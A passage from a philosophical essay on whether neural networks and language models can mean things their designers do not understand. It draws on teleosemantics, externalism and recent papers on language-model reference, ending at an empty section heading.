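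In *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, Müller (2009) had earlier given a reason to doubt that a computer could acquire meaning at all. Uses of the word "gold" are causally connected to the metal, but also to jewellers' shops, chemistry textbooks and undetected fakes. Müller held that only a speaker's intention to refer to the metal singles out the right connection. A machine that only manipulates symbols starts with no intentions or desires, so it can't single out any connection. This argument assumes that only an intention could do this, but Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan both proposed that a history of learning or selection could do it instead.

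### Dretske: how information becomes meaning

Dretske started from information, which exists whether or not anyone uses it. Smoke carries the information that there is a fire, and tree rings carry information about a tree's age. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) he set a strict requirement. A signal carries the information that something is F only if, given the signal and the background conditions,

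P(F | signal) = 1.

At this stage there can be no mistakes. If burning toast and smoke machines are common in a building, smoke there doesn't carry the information that there is a fire, so it isn't a false sign when there is none.

Learning, as Dretske described it in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), makes mistakes possible. Suppose the robot from Ressler's kitchen stores meat. It gains a point for every piece that is still good after a week and loses one for every piece that has spoiled. D happens to be active only when the fat has started to spoil, so D carries information about spoiling, but this information doesn't affect anything yet.

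Training then strengthens the connection between D and the movement that throws meat away, because throwing meat away when D is active raises the score. It raises the score because D indicates spoiling. The information that D carries therefore helps explain why D now controls the robot's arm. Dretske called this kind of cause a structuring cause and distinguished it from a triggering cause, which sets off the arm on a particular occasion.

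In Dretske's view, D has now acquired the *function* of indicating spoiled fat. Training recruited D for this function because D already indicated spoiled fat. Anything with a function can fail to perform it. If a new kitchen soap sets off D and the robot throws away a fresh chop, D has misrepresented the chop as spoiling.

The robot's designers chose the points, but they may never have thought about the early stages of spoiling, and nobody labelled any meat for the robot. If Dretske is right, D still has a meaning and can be wrong, and the designers would have to investigate to find out what it means. Their decision that good meat earns points settles what counts as success for the robot, but not which features of the meat its internal states track in order to succeed. This answers the objection that D's function still comes from the designers.

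### Millikan: what the users of a state need

Millikan is the best-known advocate of teleosemantics, which bases a state's content on its function. Dretske also held a teleosemantic view, but he focused on what a state indicated when learning recruited it. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Millikan focused on whatever uses the state, which she called its consumer.

A beaver that senses danger splashes its tail on the water, and other beavers dive. Suppose that 19 out of 20 splashes are false alarms. Under Dretske's strict requirement, a splash carries no information about danger, because the probability of danger given a splash is only 0.05. Diving at every splash may still be worthwhile, because an unnecessary dive only interrupts feeding for a few minutes, while ignoring a real warning can be fatal. Beavers still respond to splashes because there was danger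 on the occasions when diving helped, and that is why a splash means danger even though most splashes are false alarms.

For an internal state, the consumer is the part of the system that acts on it. The state's content is whatever had to be true of the world for that part to succeed in the way that explains why selection or learning kept it. In the meat robot, the consumer is whatever moves the arm. Throwing away a piece of meat helped only if the meat was going to go off, so Millikan's approach suggests that D means roughly "this will go off". That is close to Dretske's "the fat has started to spoil", but Dretske's version could be true when Millikan's is false. If a new preservative stopped the process, meat whose fat had started to spoil might still keep for a week.

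### Fifty wolves and fifty dogs

Suppose designers want a network that distinguishes wolves from dogs. They train it on 50 photographs of wolves, all standing on snow, and 50 of dogs, all on grass. After training, an internal state W is on for every wolf and off for every dog, and the network prints "wolf" whenever W is on. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately did something similar with wolves and huskies, to see whether people would notice that a classifier was relying on snow.

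The table shows when W ought to be on if its content is "wolf", "snow" or "wolf on snow".

| Photograph | Number in training | "wolf" | "snow" | "wolf on snow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | 50 | on | on | on |
| Dog on grass | 50 | off | off | off |
| Wolf on grass | 0 | on | off | off |
| Dog on snow | 0 | off | on | off |

All three contents fit all 100 photographs, and W carries the same amount of information about each content. In this set, the probability of a wolf is 0.5 before we look at W and 1 when W is on, a gain of log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. The same figures hold for snow and for a wolf on snow. None of the photographs fall in the rows that would let us distinguish the three.

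Now someone shows the network a dog on snow, and W comes on. The printed word is wrong, but whether W is wrong depends on what it means. W is correct if it means "snow" and mistaken if it means "wolf" or "wolf on snow". Showing the network a wolf on grass would reveal what activates W, but not what W means, because a wolf detector that snow triggers by mistake may behave exactly like a snow detector that works perfectly.

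Dretske's account gives some support to both readings of W, as meaning snow and as meaning wolf. If someone had cut the wolves out of the photographs and left the snow, training might still have produced W, which suggests that it recruited W to indicate snow. But responding to snow was useful only because snow went with wolves, and it would not have helped if the dogs had been on snow too. Both facts help to explain why training kept W. Jerry Fodor raised a related objection to Dretske's earlier account, in which the learning period fixes the content. A dog on snow would have set W off if the training photographs had included one, so even during training W did not strictly carry the information that there was a wolf.

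Dretske knew of the difficulty. His 1986 essay "Misrepresentation" discusses bacteria in northern seas whose tiny internal magnets pull them towards magnetic north. In those seas that direction is also downwards, away from oxygen-rich surface water that would kill them. A bacterium moved to the southern hemisphere swims up and dies. We could say that its magnet misrepresented where the safe water is, or that it correctly indicated magnetic north, which no longer leads to safety. Dretske thought that such a simple system gives us no reason to prefer the first description. He looked for such a reason in systems that can recognise the same thing by several routes and can learn new ones. If a network also recognised wolves by their howls and tracks, and kept adding new signs, "wolf" would be what the signs had in common. A network with 100 photographs and one sign has no such range of signs.

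Karen Neander, another defender of teleosemantics, gave more weight to what a detector responds to. Her approach favours "snow", or perhaps just "white at the bottom of the picture", as the meaning of W, and on either reading W is accurate in the case of the dog.

Millikan's approach favours "wolf", though the case is clearer if W does more than print a word. Suppose W closes the gate of a sheepfold, and training depends on how many sheep survive. Closing the gate saved sheep because there were wolves outside. Snow helped W to come on at the right times, but a wolf on grass would have been just as dangerous. So W means "wolf", and it misrepresents the dog on snow. In the original network, only the unit that prints the word uses W, and that unit succeeded when the word matched a label. "Wolf" is still the better interpretation if the labels depended on wolves, but here W's content depends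 on what the people who wrote the labels were doing.

### Does it matter that the designers meant "wolf"?

Kripke's argument implies that W makes an error when it turns on for a dog on snow, because the designers wanted a wolf detector. Imagine a second team that wants a snow detector and buys the same 100 photographs. It labels the snowy ones 1 and the others 0, which gives every photograph the same label the first team gave it. If both networks start from the same weights and see the photographs in the same order, they end up identical. When a dog on snow turns W on, the first team reports a bug, while the second considers the output correct.

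The teams are entitled to judge their products differently, but that doesn't show that their intentions give W its content. The networks' training histories also differ, because the first team's labels depended on wolves and the second's on snow. A selection theorist can appeal to that difference without mentioning anyone's intentions.

To separate the two, suppose the first team gave the labelling to an assistant who glanced only at the background. The designers intended "wolf", but snow determined every label. I think the selection theories give the better answer here, because the training favoured states that tracked snow and the team's wish for a wolf detector never affected it. The intention still determines whether the team got what it wanted, but it counts towards W's content only so far as it shapes the labels, the rewards or the decision to keep the network.

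This matters for states that the designers never thought about. A sheepfold network might develop a state that tracks some oddity in the way hungry wolves walk. The designers had no intentions for that state, but if the network closes the gate partly because of it, Dretske and Millikan can still ask what the state was useful for.

### Features that people do not notice

Image classifiers seemed to provide an example. Researchers already knew that changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice could make a network classify a dog as a cat. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that these errors, which many had considered a malfunction, came from the networks using patterns that do predict the right answer but that people don't see.

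They defined a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each picture x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if on average it agrees with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0.

A feature is robust if it stays useful after the worst small change an opponent could make to the input. The features of interest were useful but not robust.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They took a training picture, say of a dog, and altered it slightly so that an existing network classified it as a randomly chosen class, say a cat. Then they labelled it "cat", although to a person it still showed a dog. They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on it, and tested that network on unaltered pictures with correct labels. It scored 63.3 per cent, compared with 95.3 per cent for a network trained on the original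 data. If the alterations had contained nothing of general use, it should have scored about 10 per cent, which is chance. In a harder version, each class received the label of the next class, so that relying on anything visible in the pictures would lead to wrong answers. The network still scored 43.7 per cent.

Later work has qualified the result. In a published discussion of the paper the same year, Preetum Nakkiran constructed alterations that fooled a network but from which a new network learned nothing useful, so at least some adversarial alterations are bugs. Ang Li and colleagues found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that non-robust features lose much of their usefulness when networks learn by methods other than classifying labelled pictures, while robust features hold up better. This suggests that the patterns depend a good deal on one way of training.

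People may also be sensitive to them to some extent. In a 2023 study in *Nature Communications*, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of subtly altered pictures and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the picture altered towards "cat" more often than chance, although they had no obvious reason to prefer either.

The experiments show that training can make a network depend on patterns its designers never had in mind, but not that the network *means* something its designers lack a concept for. A state that responds to one of these patterns may represent the pattern itself, for which we have no word. Or it may mean "cat" and rely on a strange sign of cats, in which case the designers understand what it means but not how it works. The wolf example is open to the same two interpretations, and we can't tell from the accuracy figures which is right.

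### From photographs to text

A language model that learns only from text seems to have the same problem as Harnad's dictionary, which explains words only with other words. The model represents words as vectors, or lists of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, but the similarities are still between words. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) asked how such vectors could be about anything besides text.

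They did not think adding a camera would solve the problem. They imagined an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does, and a network that learns from millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds. Its representation of "football" would be richly connected to its representations of the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick. But the network would only have dealt with recordings, and connecting one representation to another does not explain how either came to be about footballs. They thought Harnad's proposal left the same thing unexplained.

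Matching structure is not enough to give an internal state meaning either. Given a few colour words with their numerical codes, the language model GPT-3 could produce codes for other colour words, so its vectors seem to mirror some relations between colours. Coelho Mollo and Millière replied that a mapping between two sets of things is easy to find. If any mapping were enough for reference, almost anything would refer to almost everything.

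They relied instead on the two ingredients in Dretske's account, information and history. Text carries information about the world because people who deal with the world write it. Most people know of enriched uranium only through what others say, but their thoughts are still about uranium. A model trained on text could be connected to uranium in the same way.

The requirement about history is harder to meet. Learning to predict the next word gives a model only the function of getting words right, and a false sentence can be a very good prediction. But post-training often uses ratings from people who are typically told to prefer truthful answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière argued that this gives the model the function of producing true statements, so that a false one is a misrepresentation and not just an unlikely string. They thought examples in a user's prompt might have a similar effect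 for the length of a conversation. They did not claim that such a model understands anything.

This is a good application of the theory, but it has the same problem as the wolf example. A rater rewards an answer that she *believes* is true, so wherever the raters are right, "true" and "convincing to raters" fit the training equally well, just as "wolf" and "snow" did. Training on problems with checkable solutions reduces this difficulty, since a program that fails its tests earns nothing however convincing it looks, though a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. Also, a reward for true answers about bacon gives the answers a function, but we'd need a further argument to say what any particular vector inside the model has the function of representing.

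*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) does not accept even the modest conclusion, and still treats text as ungrounded, for Harnad's reasons. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, their argument mostly establishes that words have their ordinary meanings, inherited from people. Jumbly Grindrod has used Millikan's theory to reach a similar result for a model's words. A meaning that nobody assigned would have to come from internal states that training gave a function of their own.

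### How definite does a meaning have to be?

The wolf example raises an old objection to teleosemantics. A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it, most of which are flies. The state that triggers its tongue could mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", since all three fit the frog's evolutionary history. Neander preferred "small dark moving thing", because that is what the frog's visual system can detect. Millikan preferred "food", because that is what the frog's stomach needs.

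More varied training narrows the choice. If the designers add 10 dogs on snow, labelled as dogs, a network that tracks only snow will get them wrong, and further training will tend to remove its reliance on snow. If they also add 10 wolves on grass, labelled as wolves, "wolf on snow" no longer fits either. But "wolf" and "animal with a wolf's muzzle" may still fit every photograph, and no finite set of photographs will rule out every such alternative.

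A state's content can be definite enough for the state to be wrong about a dog on grass without being definite enough to settle every case. A frog cannot distinguish flies from food, so we should not expect its states to distinguish them either. Some philosophers conclude that selection cannot give a state any content, because a real thought about wolves is about wolves and nothing else, but this does not follow if content can be partly indefinite. Ressler's argument from the baritone, that the same weights could serve for smells or voices, is much weaker against a state with a history of being used for smells.

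So D may have no single right translation. If "early spoiling" and "won't keep for a week" fit D's history equally well, the maker of the smell network hasn't missed anything when she fails to choose between them.

### Swampman

Dretske and Millikan both make meaning depend on the past, and a story that Donald Davidson told in 1987 shows how odd this can seem. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and goes home to write philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman doesn't recognise these friends, because it has never met them, and that it means nothing by its words.

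Davidson accepted this result, but many philosophers use the story as an objection to teleosemantics. Swampman has no history of selection or learning, so the theory implies that it has no beliefs. Yet it would answer every question as Davidson would have, and it seems absurd to deny that it is thinking about the friend in front of it.

Millikan accepted the conclusion that Swampman has no thoughts. David Papineau has argued that teleosemantics is a theory of what beliefs actually are, as chemistry is a theory of what water is, so an imaginary creature no more refutes it than an imaginary liquid that looks like water refutes chemistry. Dretske's version can make the conclusion easier to accept, since it lets Swampman's states begin to acquire functions once it starts to learn from its successes and failures. None of these replies makes it less strange to say that Swampman has no thoughts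 in its first few minutes. Anyone who is certain that Swampman thinks from the start should conclude that history is not necessary for meaning, though it might still be one way of getting it.

A network could also have a swamp twin, if someone drew weights at random and happened to get exactly those of the trained wolf network. For 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, the chance is one in 2 to the power of 16,000, so this will never happen in practice. An ordinary copy of a trained network, by contrast, can inherit the original's history, because people made the copy from weights that training had selected.

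But something like Swampman may be common inside trained networks. Training adjusts all the weights together, and some internal states may be by-products that nothing else in the network uses. Suppose that D tracks spoiling fat by accident and has never affected what the robot does. Then D carries information, but Dretske and Millikan would both deny that it means anything. If the robot's maker notices the correlation and wires D to an alarm, she gives D a function herself. In a second robot, D might respond to the same smells, but training might have strengthened its connection to the arm because of that response. To tell these cases apart, she would have to find out how training shaped the way the rest of the network responds to D.

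## Where does the meaning of a language model's words reside?

Output D meant nothing before the network's training began, whereas a language model's words, such as "bacon", had meanings long before anyone built the model. If the model's "bacon" has that public meaning, any designer who speaks English knows it. But if the meaning depends on something inside the model, the model could print "bacon" and mean something its designers do not understand. Philosophers have proposed several places where the meaning might reside, and their proposals differ in how far they allow for this possibility.

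### Intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argued in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have meaning only if the speaker has the right intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

Their case for the first premise begins with ambiguity. Sita mistakes a cricket bat in a window for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see the cricket bat and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita has said something false. If so, her intention settles what "bat" meant, even though her hearers' interpretation was reasonable. The speaker's intention also matters for words like "tall". Suppose Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall. "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with boys his age, but false if she is comparing him with people in general.

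These examples show only that an intention selects among meanings a word already has, so they added a more general argument. Sounds and marks have no meaning of their own, and infinitely many possible languages could use the same ones, so something has to connect a speaker's words with the conventions of one language. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English but footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention determines which variety she is speaking. This intention doesn't have to be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and if her belief about the animal causes her to speak, she implicitly intends to talk about the animal.

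To support the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye looked at how models process text. Software chooses the tokens for efficiency, so they need not be units of meaning, and each token gets a number, which is the same whether "bat" means the animal or the club. The same design of network can also learn from sequences of amino acids, without any information about which kind of data it has. Finally, they compared a model with Sita, who tells someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She works out which places the question is about, remembers a subway line and names it. They argued that the model only calculates which token is likely to come next, and has no memories of Jackson Heights to consult.

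The argument from token numbers is weak. A model starts with one vector for "bat", but each layer then adjusts that vector based on the surrounding words. Emily Reif, Andy Coenen and colleagues showed in 2019 that a language model's vectors for "die" formed separate clusters for the verb, the singular of "dice" and the German article. The contrast with Sita is also overstated. When Anthropic's researchers traced how a model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an intermediate step that represented Texas. When they replaced it with California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. So the way models store tokens doesn't rule out implicit intentions, though these findings don't prove that the model intends anything, or that its vectors are about bats rather than about the words that tend to appear near "bat".

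If the premises are true, present models mean nothing that their designers could fail to understand. A future model with the right intentions might mean something its designers did not understand, but within limits. Hattiangadi and Schoubye denied that a speaker can make a word mean whatever she likes. For example, Sita can't use "boot" to mean part of a car in Toronto, because she has no reason to expect anyone to understand her. By the same standard, a model could not give a word a meaning that no reader had any chance of recognising, although the thought behind the word might still be one that nobody else could grasp.

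### Elms, arthritis and Peano

Externalists hold that a word's meaning depends partly on history and surroundings outside the speaker. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech. He had much the same idea of each, roughly that of a large deciduous tree, but when he said "elm" he still referred to elms, because he relied on other people who could tell the trees apart. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour.

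He also imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid that looks and tastes like water is a different chemical, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. An English speaker on Earth and her double on Twin Earth could have had all the same ideas about what they called "water", but she was talking about H₂O and her double was talking about XYZ.

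Tyler Burge extended the point from words to thoughts in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979). In his example, a man who knows a good deal about his arthritis tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the man accepts the correction. So he had a false belief about arthritis rather than a true belief about a condition he had defined himself. Burge then imagined a community in which people also use "arthritis" for certain pains in the thigh. The same man, physically unchanged, would have said something true there, and his belief would have been about a different condition.

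Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied these ideas to language models in "Do Language Models' Words Refer?" (2024). Suppose Luke has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. He reads an article that consists of one sentence, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and repeats it. The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this, but Luke has still said something about Peano. Although he has no true beliefs about Peano and couldn't recognize him, acquiring the name from people who use it for Peano was enough. A language model also acquires the name from such people, since its training data consists of what Mandelkern and Linzen called "forms with particular histories of meaningful use".

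This argument works only if the model takes part in the community's practice. Kripke held that to take part, someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she breaks the chain. Mandelkern and Linzen replied that any such intention must be very slight, since most speakers couldn't describe it, and they left open whether a model could have it.

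In a 2024 reply, Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy accepted much of the argument, but only for a narrow class of expressions, most clearly proper names. They thought that reference for other expressions depends more on what happens in a speaker's mind, so a result about "Peano" doesn't apply to language in general.

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) objected that history alone cannot determine even what "water" refers to. To explain why the word refers to H₂O, we must explain why it refers to that rather than something else. History explains why it doesn't refer to XYZ, since no XYZ was around when people acquired the word, but not why it doesn't refer to oxygen, which was present wherever there was water. Ostertag pointed out that deferring to chemists doesn't settle the matter either, because what they count as water varies with the experiment. Isotopes matter to someone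 measuring an isotope-sensitive reaction, but not to someone asking for more water for a warm bath. He concluded that reference requires something more than history, and doubted that models have the intentions Kripke would have required.

The objection refutes the claim that history alone makes words refer, but it is weaker against the claim that a model inherits reference from English speakers. English speakers were already using "water" to refer to H₂O, and not to oxygen, before anyone trained a model, whatever made that possible. The aardvark example is a bigger problem for inheritance. A model may write "Napoleon" in an essay about Waterloo and again in a story about a pet aardvark, and the name has the same history in the training data both times. The two uses differ in the text around the name and in how the model responds to that text.

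If meaning resides in the community, designers can be ignorant of it in an ordinary way. An engineer who can't recognise an elm doesn't fully know what her model's "elm" refers to, but a botanist could show her. Some facts about the referent may be unknown to everyone, as when nobody in 1750 knew that water was H2O. But on this view a model cannot have a private sense for a public word. If it started applying "arthritis" to thighs, by Burge's reasoning it would be making a mistake about arthritis, and we would have to say the same about the odd words in some models' reasoning text.

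### A language that already exists

Jumbly Grindrod's "Large Language Models and Linguistic Intentionality" (2024) argues that we should ask whether a model's words have linguistic content, rather than whether its internal states meet the conditions for having mental content, as discussions of models often do. A sentence belongs to a language that existed before the speaker did, and can get its meaning from that language. So a model's sentences might be meaningful even if the model has no thoughts.

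Grindrod tested this on two theories. The philosopher Gareth Evans divided the people who use a name into producers, who have dealt with the bearer, and consumers, who have only picked up the name and some information that goes with it. Consumers can use the name to refer, but they don't determine whom it refers to. A model fits the role of a consumer fairly well. In Ruth Millikan's theory, a word survives because speakers and hearers benefit from it, and each new use copies earlier uses along with their function. A model's use of a word also copies earlier uses.

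This is the simplest way to give a model's words their ordinary meanings, since it requires only that the model continue an existing practice. The same requirement makes it hard for those words to acquire new meanings. Practices sometimes change without anyone planning it, though. Evans discussed the name "Madagascar", which once referred to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied the name to the island, and enough people followed him that it became the island's name. Similarly, if a model misapplied a term in millions of answers and readers adopted the new use, the term would change its meaning without the designers' knowledge. But by then many people would be using it in the new way, and the designers could ask them what it meant.

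### The octopus on the telegraph line

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that no system can learn meaning from text alone. They treated meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers want to convey with them:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents. Each pair (e, i) in M joins an expression to an intent that a speaker can use it to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. Since these intents usually concern things outside language, someone who has seen only expressions has not seen the intents paired with them.

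They illustrated this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and talking by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics, and after a while it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a catapult she has made for throwing coconuts, the octopus can get away with praising it. Then a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, and it can't help her.

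Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a language model from 2019, a similar question, and its answers were useless. Current chatbots usually give sensible advice about bears, because people have written plenty of it. So the octopus failed partly because it had so little to read. But Bender and Koller could reply that an octopus that had read more would only be passing on good advice, without ever having connected the words with the things they refer to.

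Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) questioned whether words need a connection to things in the world to have meaning. They argued that much of a word's meaning comes from its conceptual role, which is how the associated concept relates to other concepts in thinking. For example, "justice" is meaningful although we can't point to the thing it names, and knowing what it means involves knowing how it relates to fairness, punishment and desert. A model that has learned from text how concepts relate to one another may therefore have captured an important part of what words mean, even without access to the things themselves.

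Hattiangadi and Schoubye tested this idea on "and", a word that should suit it well. The conceptual role of "and" consists of two rules: we may infer "A and B" from A and B taken separately, and we may infer either part from "A and B". But an electrical switch that gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high follows the same pattern without expressing the thought that two things are both true. The pattern belongs to the word "and" only if A and B already stand for statements. As with Ressler's baritone, the same structure can fit quite different subjects. A defender of conceptual roles could include in a word's role the circumstances in which people use it and what they do as a result, but then its meaning would no longer depend only on relations among internal states.

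Of the proposed locations, this one leaves the most room for a meaning the designers don't understand. If a model's concept of risk is connected to its other concepts in ways that no person's is, then its word "risk" has a meaning that no person's word has. But the theory makes such differences too easy to find. A zookeeper and a hiker draw different conclusions from "there's a bear", so on a strict version of the theory they don't mean quite the same thing by "bear", although they have no trouble talking to each other. To claim that designers don't understand a model's word, we would need to show that the word's role in the model differs from its role in people much more than its role differs from one person to another.

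### The reader

Anyone who thinks that a model's words are meaningless must explain why people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answered with an example adapted from Putnam, in which an ant crawling over sand leaves a trail that happens to look like "A bat is stuck in the window". A passer-by will automatically read it as if an English speaker had written it, while knowing that the ant said nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye used the term "ersatz meaning" for meaning that we attribute through this kind of pretence.

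Hattiangadi and Schoubye think we do the same with chatbots. Someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and the model replies that a bat is a mammal that can. We take "bat" to mean the animal because only that reading answers the question and teaches us something true. They say a reader who took it to mean a cricket bat would have chosen badly but would not, strictly speaking, have misunderstood. That is hard to accept, because such a reader seems to have got the sentence wrong, unlike someone who sees a camel rather than a whale in a cloud.

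If readers supply the meaning of a machine's words, its designers may not understand that meaning, just as an engineer may not understand the Chinese text a printer produces. But on this view, a machine can't mean something that no human understands.

### Lucie's credit score

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) wanted to explain how a machine's output could have a meaning before anyone read it, even if the machine had nothing like a human mind. In their example, Lucie applies for a mortgage at an imaginary bank, whose neural network, SmartCredit, gives her a score of 550 out of 1,000, which is too low. She asks why "550" is about her creditworthiness at all. The bank shows her a diagram of the network, with 10 layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections. She points to a unit in the middle whose output begins with 13,483 and asks what that number means, and the bank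 says it means nothing by itself.

Cappelen and Dever thought Lucie was looking in the wrong place. They proposed to explain the meaning of "550" by what connects the network with its surroundings, much as a banknote's value comes from how people use it rather than from its threads. But existing externalist theories describe creatures like us. In Kripke's account, someone first attaches a name to a thing, perhaps by pointing, and later speakers pass the name on with the intention of preserving its reference. SmartCredit has never pointed at anything and has no such intentions.

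So they looked for a more abstract version of the same pattern that both people and machines could fit, a procedure they called anthropocentric abstraction. In SmartCredit's case, training takes the place of pointing. Programmers label old cases "high risk" or "low risk" and score the network's answers against the labels. On this proposal, SmartCredit's output means "high risk" because the scoring tied it to the property of being high risk.

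Cappelen and Dever admitted that the proposal leaves much undecided. Suppose a programmer, Pat, labels past borrowers by whether they defaulted, but mistakenly labels three reliable customers, A, B and C, as high risk. If the output means whatever the cases with that label have in common, it means "high risk, or one of A, B and C". If it means what Pat intended, it means "high risk". Pat might also invent some borrowers, who never repaid or defaulted on anything, so the only thing they share may be that Pat considers them risky.

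The scoring formula raises a similar question. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.01 to "high risk" for a customer who is in fact high risk, and a later version assigns 0.001. The Brier score, which adds up squared errors, rises by less than 2 per cent, from 1.9602 to 1.9960, while the base-10 logarithmic penalty rises from 2 to 3. Because the two formulas penalize bad mistakes so differently, they can produce networks that behave differently, and a theory of content has to account for whether both networks still mean "high risk".

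To make such choices, Cappelen and Dever adapted a principle from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. In Williamson's example, Alex believes that faces reveal character, looks at Bea and wrongly concludes that she has three traits. By chance, a stranger in New Zealand called Ceres has exactly those traits. If we interpreted Alex to make as many of his beliefs true as possible, his "she" would refer to Ceres, which is absurd. Williamson proposed maximising knowledge instead. The only relevant thing Alex *knows* is that the woman he sees is in front of him, so "she" refers to Bea. Cappelen and Dever recommended the theory of reference that gives the most knowledge to the people who interpret the machine, rather than to the machine itself. This seems to favour "high risk" in the case of Pat's mistakes, because a bank can do more with that than with a content that mentions three irrelevant customers.

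Hattiangadi and Schoubye objected that causation is everywhere and most effects don't represent their causes. This is a fair objection to a theory that relies on causation alone, but teleosemantics can draw the distinction based on the function for which training preserved the output.

How much Pat can fail to understand depends on the version of the proposal. If Pat's intention determines what the output means, then Pat knows its meaning even if nobody can follow the calculation. If the labelled cases determine it, Pat can be wrong about the meaning, as the wolf network's designers were about their assistant's labels. Cappelen and Dever warned against the tempting idea that neural networks represent vast combinations of properties that no human could comprehend. They thought people arrive at this idea by looking for content in the computation. But their proposal covers outputs that people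 have labelled. They left internal states for later, so Lucie's 13,483 could still mean something strange.

### How a library could produce a new sentence

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald devised a test that distinguishes these views. They first defended the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are a cultural technology, like the library or the printing press. Their version, which they called bibliotechnism, adds that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, so their words can only have derivative meaning, which comes from words that people wrote. For example, if a page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier and gets copied by accident, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet.

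Unlike a photocopier, however, language models write sentences that nobody has written before. To explain how new sentences could inherit meaning, Lederman and Mahowald started with simpler programs. One hypothetical program picks single words at random from a pile of human text and prints them. Each word is a copy and keeps its meaning. But if the program printed "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it would do so by chance, and the sentence as a whole would mean no more than marks made by wind in sand. A second hypothetical program takes a human sentence and replaces each name with another. It might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, even if nobody has ever considered it, because the program preserves the original sentence's structure.

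Lederman and Mahowald argued that a language model preserves intelligibility, even though it has no single original to preserve. By intelligible text, they mean text that someone could understand by the conventions of the language. Their rough test for whether a process is sensitive to such a property is whether it reliably produces output with the property when given material that has it, and output without the property when given material that lacks it. Language models trained on ordinary writing mostly produce text that people can understand, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. So a model's sentences can inherit from human text both their words and, indirectly, whatever combines words into a sentence.

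Hattiangadi and Schoubye replied that a photocopy is meaningful only because the machine hasn't altered the text. They also imagined a language, English\*, with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If the training data had contained the same strings but been in English\*, the model would have ended up with the same weights and printed the same outputs. They inferred that models respond to statistical patterns and not to intelligibility.

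But a photocopier would also make the same copy whether the author wrote the page in English or in English\*, and the copy would mean whatever the original meant. Lederman and Mahowald had made a related point, that a copier reacts only to ink and still reliably turns words into words. So if the example of English\* showed that a model's text can't inherit its meaning, it would show the same about photocopies. The objection about altered text is more serious, because no one has said exactly how much a text can be rearranged and still keep its meaning.

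If bibliotechnism is right, a language model's words are as familiar to us as the words in a library's books, because some person has already given each word its meaning. The model might still combine them into a claim that its designers could not follow, just as they might not follow a new theorem.

### Marion Starlight

When a language model makes up a new name for a particular thing, the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text. Lederman and Mahowald asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, refer to that person by an unrelated made-up name, and state true facts about the person without revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, joined the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Maximilien Robespierre, though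 nobody had used it for him before.

They thought there was an even stronger case, in which a user asks a model to make a new picture out of typed characters, name its parts and describe it using the names. The parts did not exist until the model made them, so nobody can have referred to them before. Any account on which the model merely passes on existing reference has trouble explaining how the new names refer. That includes bibliotechnism, as well as Mandelkern and Linzen's appeal to the history of words and Grindrod's appeal to an existing language, unless they add something about how new names arise.

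A bibliotechnist may look for human intentions elsewhere in the process. Coelho Mollo and Millière gave post-training a central role, but Lederman and Mahowald expected models without post-training to do the tasks well enough that the case for their names referring would be just as strong. The models' creators might seem a better source of intentions, since the maker of a precise thermometer intends every reading to stand for a temperature, including temperatures nobody has thought about. But suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are and another builds an identical model as a chatbot. If reference depended on the creators' intentions, "Marion Starlight" might refer to someone only when the second team's model printed it, which would be odd.

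### Could the user or the reader have fixed the reference?

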